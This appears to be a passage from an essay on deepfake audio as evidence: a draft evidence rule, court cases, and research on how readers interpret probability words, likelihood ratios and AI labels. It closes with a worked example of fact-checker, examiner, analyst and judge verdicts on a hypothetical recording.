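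Opponents of the draft worry about the burden on litigants. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, presses the committee on whether the draft is necessary and whether it would be workable for companies. *DeMissie v. Ford*, a 2026 case in Nevada, shows how much work even a weak challenge can create. A man who had been in a scuffle with casino security claimed that deepfake speech had been inserted into the footage, and pointed to a jolt lasting 2.44 seconds. The police and the casino's owner answered with sworn statements, one of them from a forensic analyst, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. Capra thinks a clear threshold would have helped, but it might not have saved much work, because the judge would still have had to decide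 whether the jolt was evidence of fabrication.

A threshold also gives litigants a reason to shop for a detector that will meet it. If ten programs each wrongly flag 5% of genuine recordings and err independently, the chance that at least one flags a genuine recording is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 programs it is about 64%. The chance would be lower for programs trained on the same data, because their errors would overlap, but a determined litigant can keep trying. The draft requires notice of the evidence a challenger intends to present. It should also require the challenger to disclose every test that did not flag the recording.

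Courts that set no threshold for deepfake claims also run into problems. In February 2026 New York's highest court ruled 4–3, in *Matter of M.S.*, that a family court should not have relied on videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The majority noted that someone who had held the videos was technically skilled. It gave no weight to the furniture matching the real room, because forgers often alter real footage. Technical skill is not evidence that anyone altered the videos, though the majority's point about the furniture is fair. The dissenters quoted draft Rule 901(c) with approval and warned that parties would now have to disprove unsupported deepfake claims. Under the draft, the videos would probably have faced only the ordinary test. The Iowa court in *Amyda* reached that result without a new rule, which suggests that some courts need the draft more than others.

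The draft rule could be harder on a defendant who offers a recording than on a prosecutor who does. Suppose a defendant has a voicemail in which another man confesses to the crime. Prosecutors can obtain a laboratory report far more easily than he can, and one report might be enough to trigger the higher standard. He would then have to prove that the voicemail is probably genuine before the jury could hear it, although at trial he only needs to raise a reasonable doubt. The draft makes no exception for this case, and the committee should consider one.

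### After the October panel

In May 2026 the committee postponed both drafts until its autumn meeting to hear from technical experts. It wanted advice on whether Rule 901(c) should cover all AI or only generative AI, and on whether courts needed the rule now, later or at all. The panel met on 15 October 2026 and included Hany Farid and speakers from OpenAI and Meta. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that Meta also cautioned that deepfakes could challenge the courts.

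OpenAI's warning supports doing something but weakens the case for this draft. If no test can reliably identify a deepfake, the victim of a good one may have no technical evidence to justify an inquiry. The best system in SAFE caught only 39% of laundered clips, so victims of the other 61% would have had no detection result to cite. They would need other evidence, such as proof that they were elsewhere or that no call took place. Without it, the forged recording would reach the jury under the same low standard as today.

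The draft has not become a rule, and its prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Under the timetable Capra described, if the committee approved the draft for comment in spring 2027, it could take effect no earlier than December 2029. For now, a federal judge can require a challenger to give some reason for suspecting a deepfake, as eight of the surveyed judges did, but cannot require the proponent to show that the recording is probably genuine, because Rule 901(a) requires less.

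## How readers understand uncertain verdicts

A judge either admits a recording or excludes it, but fact-checkers, examiners and analysts often have to describe a probability. They wrote "almost certainly" about the bin Laden tape, "likely fake" about the Vance clip and "highly unlikely" about synthesis in the Hasina call, and few said what probability they meant. Psychologists have found that readers of such phrases tend to guess probabilities too close to 50%, and that a weak finding in favour of a claim can make them doubt it.

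### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives each of its seven probability terms a fixed range. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues tested how the public read the terms in the panel's 2007 report, and later repeated the work in 24 countries. The vast majority of participants put "very likely" at around 70%, according to the university's news site, Fordham Now.

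Readers did better when the researchers printed the numbers beside the words. For the most extreme terms, this doubled the share of interpretations that matched the panel's definitions. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that even then only 40% of people gave matching percentages. Budescu told them that some participants may have let their own beliefs influence their answers, although the researchers had stressed that they were not asking for opinions. A voter's dislike of a politician may likewise influence how they interpret "likely fake".

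Readers tend to overestimate small probabilities when they are expressed in words. A review of medicine leaflets, *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, describes a test on 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" put the chance at 18% on average, while those who read the equivalent number put it at 2.1%. If people read "highly unlikely" the same way, an examiner who means a 2% chance may be understood to mean 20%.

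Experts also disagree about what words like "likely" mean. In a Scottish study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, including one who took it to mean 8%. According to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, "likely" means 80% to 100% for the US National Weather Service and 66% to 100% for the IPCC. On the American intelligence scale, its upper limit is 80%. Experts who all call a clip "likely fake" may therefore have quite different probabilities in mind.

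Wintle and colleagues tested the American intelligence scale on 924 people. Some participants saw the numerical range in brackets after each term, some could click to open the full table, some could hover over the term to see its range, and the rest saw only words. Readings matched the official range 32% of the time with words alone and 66% with the brackets. The table and the hover text did not substantially improve understanding, so few readers would probably benefit from an outlet explaining its terms on a separate methods page.

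Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words, numbers and both together as ways to communicate probability in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement between senders and receivers than words alone on three measures. Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, go further and urge intelligence agencies to reconsider using words at all. They concede that analysts find numbers harder to produce and that some readers handle them badly, but think training can reduce both problems.

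Words are still worth keeping because, as Collins and Mandel (2019) found in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability. Numbers convey the probability more clearly. A person deciding whether to share a clip wants the recommendation, while an editor deciding whether to call someone a forger needs the probability. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) also found that people passed on numbers more accurately than words when relaying messages from official documents on subjects such as public health and the economy. That matters for disputed recordings, because five of the six outlets that covered the Vance clip dropped the word "likely" from their headline or rating.

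### When weak support counts against a claim

Forensic examiners who report a likelihood ratio often translate it into a phrase such as "moderate support". Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, tested whether the phrase and the number have the same effect in two experiments on undergraduates and online recruits. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, published by the National Association of Science Writers, describes mock jurors who received evidence with a ratio of 4.5 in favour of guilt. Those who saw the number thought the defendant slightly more guilty than before, but those who saw the verbal equivalent, "weak or limited" evidence, thought him less guilty, which psychologists call the weak-evidence effect.

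The second group made a serious error, because a ratio of 4.5 should raise a juror who begins at 20% to 53%. Jurors may hear "weak support for the claim that he did it" as "he probably didn't do it", confusing the strength of the evidence with the probability of guilt. They may also reason that the prosecution would have offered stronger evidence if it had any. That inference can be sensible for a whole case, but not for one laboratory test.

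Detector results often fall in this low range. In the SAFE challenge, a flag from the best system had a likelihood ratio of about 5 when the organisers had laundered the synthetic clips. An examiner who calls that "weak support for synthesis" may convince a jury that the recording is genuine.

No single way of explaining forensic evidence works for every kind of evidence. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, gave 541 people a DNA match or a matching shoeprint and had an expert explain its strength in different ways. Verdicts followed the strength of the DNA evidence whichever explanation people read, but followed the strength of the shoeprint evidence only when the expert stated the chance that an unrelated shoe would match. People seem to come to court with their own view of each technique. In another mock-jury experiment, by the forensic statistics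 centre CSAFE, participants gave voice comparison less weight than fingerprints and returned fewer guilty verdicts based on it.

A phrase can also overstate a finding. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports that the observed likelihood ratios were modest compared with what examiners' phrases imply, and that organisations had adopted those phrases without validating them. According to *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, Britain's forensic regulator forbids converting a phrase back into a number. The guide *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* recommends giving the number first, then the phrase if one is wanted, and suggests a short table of how the result would change several starting odds. The table shows readers that a weak result still raises the probability.

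### "Unproven" and "AI-generated"

Fact-checkers rarely publish inconclusive verdicts. Of the 272 verdicts that *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) collected through Google's fact-check search, 80% amounted to "false" and 8% to "unratable".

The wording of an uncertain verdict changes what people believe. Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, showed 11,145 young American adults rumours that Snopes had listed as unproven, with a randomly chosen verdict or none. People shown "Mixed Evidence" believed the rumours about as much as people shown no verdict. "Lack of Evidence" lowered belief by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, almost as much as "Mostly False" did.

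DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found the reverse in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They asked 2,159 Americans about 40 political headlines, some with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 percentage points when ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer, and belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when it wrongly called them false. The rise came from only two headlines, but ChatGPT's phrasing may explain it. Its uncertain answers often began "It is possible that" and then repeated the claim, whereas Park's label referred to something missing. An inconclusive verdict on a recording should therefore mention both possibilities, as in "We cannot tell whether this recording is genuine or synthetic." "No evidence that it is genuine" would push readers towards thinking it is fake, and "no evidence of AI" would push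 them towards thinking it is genuine.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested labels on posts with misleading AI-generated pictures, which they showed to 7,579 Americans. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that gave the AI origin and warned that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34. Stating the origin alone had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

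All of those posts were misleading, so the experiments could not show how a label affects belief in a true claim. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 people judge 24 posts, half with AI images and half with human-made ones. Half of the posts in each group were true. Participants who saw labels rejected more of the false claims with AI images, but also more of the true ones. They believed more of the false claims with human-made images, apparently because no label warned them. They still relied on the labels when a third were wrong.

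It is more reasonable to conclude "she didn't say it" from the label "synthetic" when the label is on a leaked recording than when it is on a news illustration. But labelling some clips is also dangerous because it may make people trust the clips a newsroom has not tested more, including genuine speech that somebody has cut or taken out of context.

Telling people that AI wrote something may not undo its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of participants who saw an authorship label on a policy message believed it, yet the label did not significantly affect how much the message changed their attitudes. This result may not carry over to audio, because a policy argument can be good whoever wrote it, but a recorded confession matters only if the person confessed. None of these experiments tested the hedged label "likely AI-generated"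 on a voice recording.

### What uncertainty and mistakes do to trust

Editors sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) ran a survey experiment on pandemic statistics with 10,519 people in several countries. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* reports that a numerical range did not harm trust in the source, but vague statements that uncertainty existed could. "Between 80% and 95%" is therefore probably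 safer for an outlet's reputation, and more useful, than "we cannot be certain".

A wrong verdict does more harm than an uncertain one. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed people simulated Twitter feeds in which a news outlet retracted a false story. The retraction improved the accuracy of people's beliefs more than information from third parties did, but it lowered trust in the outlet. A 2023 summary with the same title from News Co/Lab, the journalism project that took part, gives the sample as 2,862 people. The loss of trust does not justify hiding an error, because an outlet that hides one keeps trust it has not earned.

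A retraction also doesn't fully repair the damage. Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) found that people change their beliefs less when information is withdrawn than when they receive new information that should have the same effect. If a fact-checker calls a genuine recording a deepfake and then retracts the verdict, some readers will still think it is fake. The first verdict therefore matters more than the correction, which is a good reason to state the uncertainty from the start.

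Even correct verdicts can reduce trust, so trust alone is a poor measure of an outlet's work. Stein and Meyersohn, in *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims*, found this loss of trust among American readers, and Stein told PsyPost that it held for both liberals and conservatives. In two Chilean experiments with 1,472 people, *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found that political fact-checks corrected false beliefs but reduced people's trust in the news.

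### The parts of a verdict

These findings, and the disputes over recordings, suggest that a verdict on a recording needs seven parts:

1. The question it answers, whether about synthesis, the speaker's identity or editing.
2. The finding, in a sentence that names both possibilities if it is inconclusive.
3. The probability, as a word with its range in brackets beside it. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let writers narrow the range where the data allow, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".
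4. The confidence behind the probability, in a separate sentence that says how good the evidence is.
5. The kinds of evidence, so that readers can see whether four scores came from four methods or from one.
6. Any disagreement, including tests that pointed the other way.
7. What would change the finding, such as an original file or a witness.

The argument against this is that few people will read it. Farid thinks a fake has its effect within about 20 minutes, and a label, unlike an article, travels with the post. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) said people understand a label such as "false" instantly. The AI-label experiments support this view, since a few words were enough to lower belief. Having seven parts would also make it easier for partisans to quote selectively.

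But the same fact-checkers worried that labels make reality "much simpler than it is", and one, from Poland, would rather have readers remember a short sentence than a single word. That sentence can be a headline, such as "No source found for treasurer recording", which a reporter can establish within the hour. The claim about AI can follow once somebody has tested the file. A single label is justified when the evidence is overwhelming, as it was for the cloned Biden calls after the consultant admitted ordering them. An outlet that prints "AI-generated" without qualification whenever the probability is 85% will be wrong about 15 times in 100 and will have to retract.

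### One clip, four verdicts

Suppose a 40-second recording appears online in which a woman who sounds like a city's treasurer offers a builder a contract in return for money. She says she is speaking at the city's depot that Tuesday. The treasurer says AI made the recording. The account that posted it is new, names no source and does not answer questions. Investigators have the following evidence:

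- A laboratory tested a detector on genuine phone recordings of the treasurer and on clones of her voice. It caught 80% of the clones and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine recordings. It flags the clip, so the likelihood ratio is 8 in favour of synthesis.
- A free detector gives a score of 30% for "synthetic". Nobody has tested it on phone recordings.
- Speaker-comparison software gives a likelihood ratio of 200 for the treasurer's voice against another woman's. A good clone would score about as well.
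- An examiner finds no cuts, but a messaging app has re-encoded the file.
- The depot's entry log does not list the treasurer on that Tuesday. The log would miss her on 40% of real visits, and would lack her name in 80% of forgeries, since a forger might happen to choose a day when she was there. The ratio is 2.

The likelihood ratios of 8 and 2 multiply to 16 because the detector's errors are independent of gaps in the log. If half of unsourced, denied clips are synthetic, the probability that this one is synthetic is 94%. If a fifth are, it is 80%, and if a tenth are, it is 64%. If the fact-checker and the analyst both consider a base rate between a fifth and a half reasonable, they should both put the probability between 80% and 94%.

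The fact-checker could write:

> **Recording of treasurer seeking a bribe has no known source and is very likely AI-generated**
>
> We checked whether the treasurer said these words. We found no witness and no original recording. AI very likely (80% to 95%) generated the speech. Our confidence in that estimate is low because it depends on one well-tested detector, an incomplete entry log and our assumption that at least a fifth of clips like this are fake. A free detector slightly favored real speech, but nobody has tested it on phone calls. The voice matches the treasurer's, but a good clone would match too. We will revise this verdict if anyone produces the original file or a witness to the conversation.

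This has all seven parts because the public will see nothing else. It does not say "is AI-generated" because part of the range falls below the 90% an editor may require before making that accusation. The headline puts the missing source first because that claim does not depend on a detector.

The forensic examiner could write:

> The detector's result is about 8 times more probable if a machine produced the speech than if the treasurer spoke it. This weakly supports synthesis and is not evidence that the recording is genuine. If the court thought synthesis 20% probable before this test, the result would raise that to 67%. If it thought synthesis 50% probable, the result would raise that to 89%. The voice comparison strongly favours the treasurer's voice over another woman's but cannot distinguish her speech from a clone of it. I found no cuts, though re-encoding may have hidden some.

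The examiner gives no probability that the clip is synthetic, because that probability depends on the base rate and the entry log, which are for the court to weigh. The second sentence guards against the weak-evidence effect. The examples of starting probabilities serve the same purpose as the table in the DNA guide.

The intelligence analyst, whose reader is an official deciding whether to let the treasurer sign a large contract next week, could write:

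> We judge that the recording is very likely (80–95%) synthetic. We have low confidence in this judgement because most of the evidence comes from one validated detector and an incomplete entry log. We cannot say who made the recording. If it is genuine, the treasurer may have taken money from a bidder. A second official could review the contract at little cost. Access to the poster's phone would probably settle the question.

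The analyst gives the same probability as the fact-checker, since both use all the evidence, and again states confidence in a separate sentence. The analyst also explains what follows if the judgement is wrong, because the official has to act before anyone can settle the matter. A remaining 5% to 20% chance that the treasurer is corrupt is enough to justify a minor precaution, but not enough to justify a newspaper in printing that she might be.

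The judge's verdict depends on who has to prove what. Suppose the city dismissed the treasurer over the recording, she went to court, and the city must show that she more likely than not said these words. A judge sitting without a jury could write:

> The city has not proved that the treasurer spoke the words on the recording, and it has offered no other evidence of misconduct. The dismissal cannot stand. The court makes no finding on whether the recording is synthetic.

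The judge gives no percentage and does not need one, because the city would lose even if she had started out thinking the clip was 90% likely to be genuine. The detector and the log would lower that to 36%. She can leave open whether AI made the clip, the question everyone else tried to answer, because only the city had to prove anything. If the treasurer instead sued the person who posted the clip and had to prove it was synthetic, the same evidence would probably be enough for a civil judgment. It would not be enough to convict that person of forgery, and it does not show that they made the clip.
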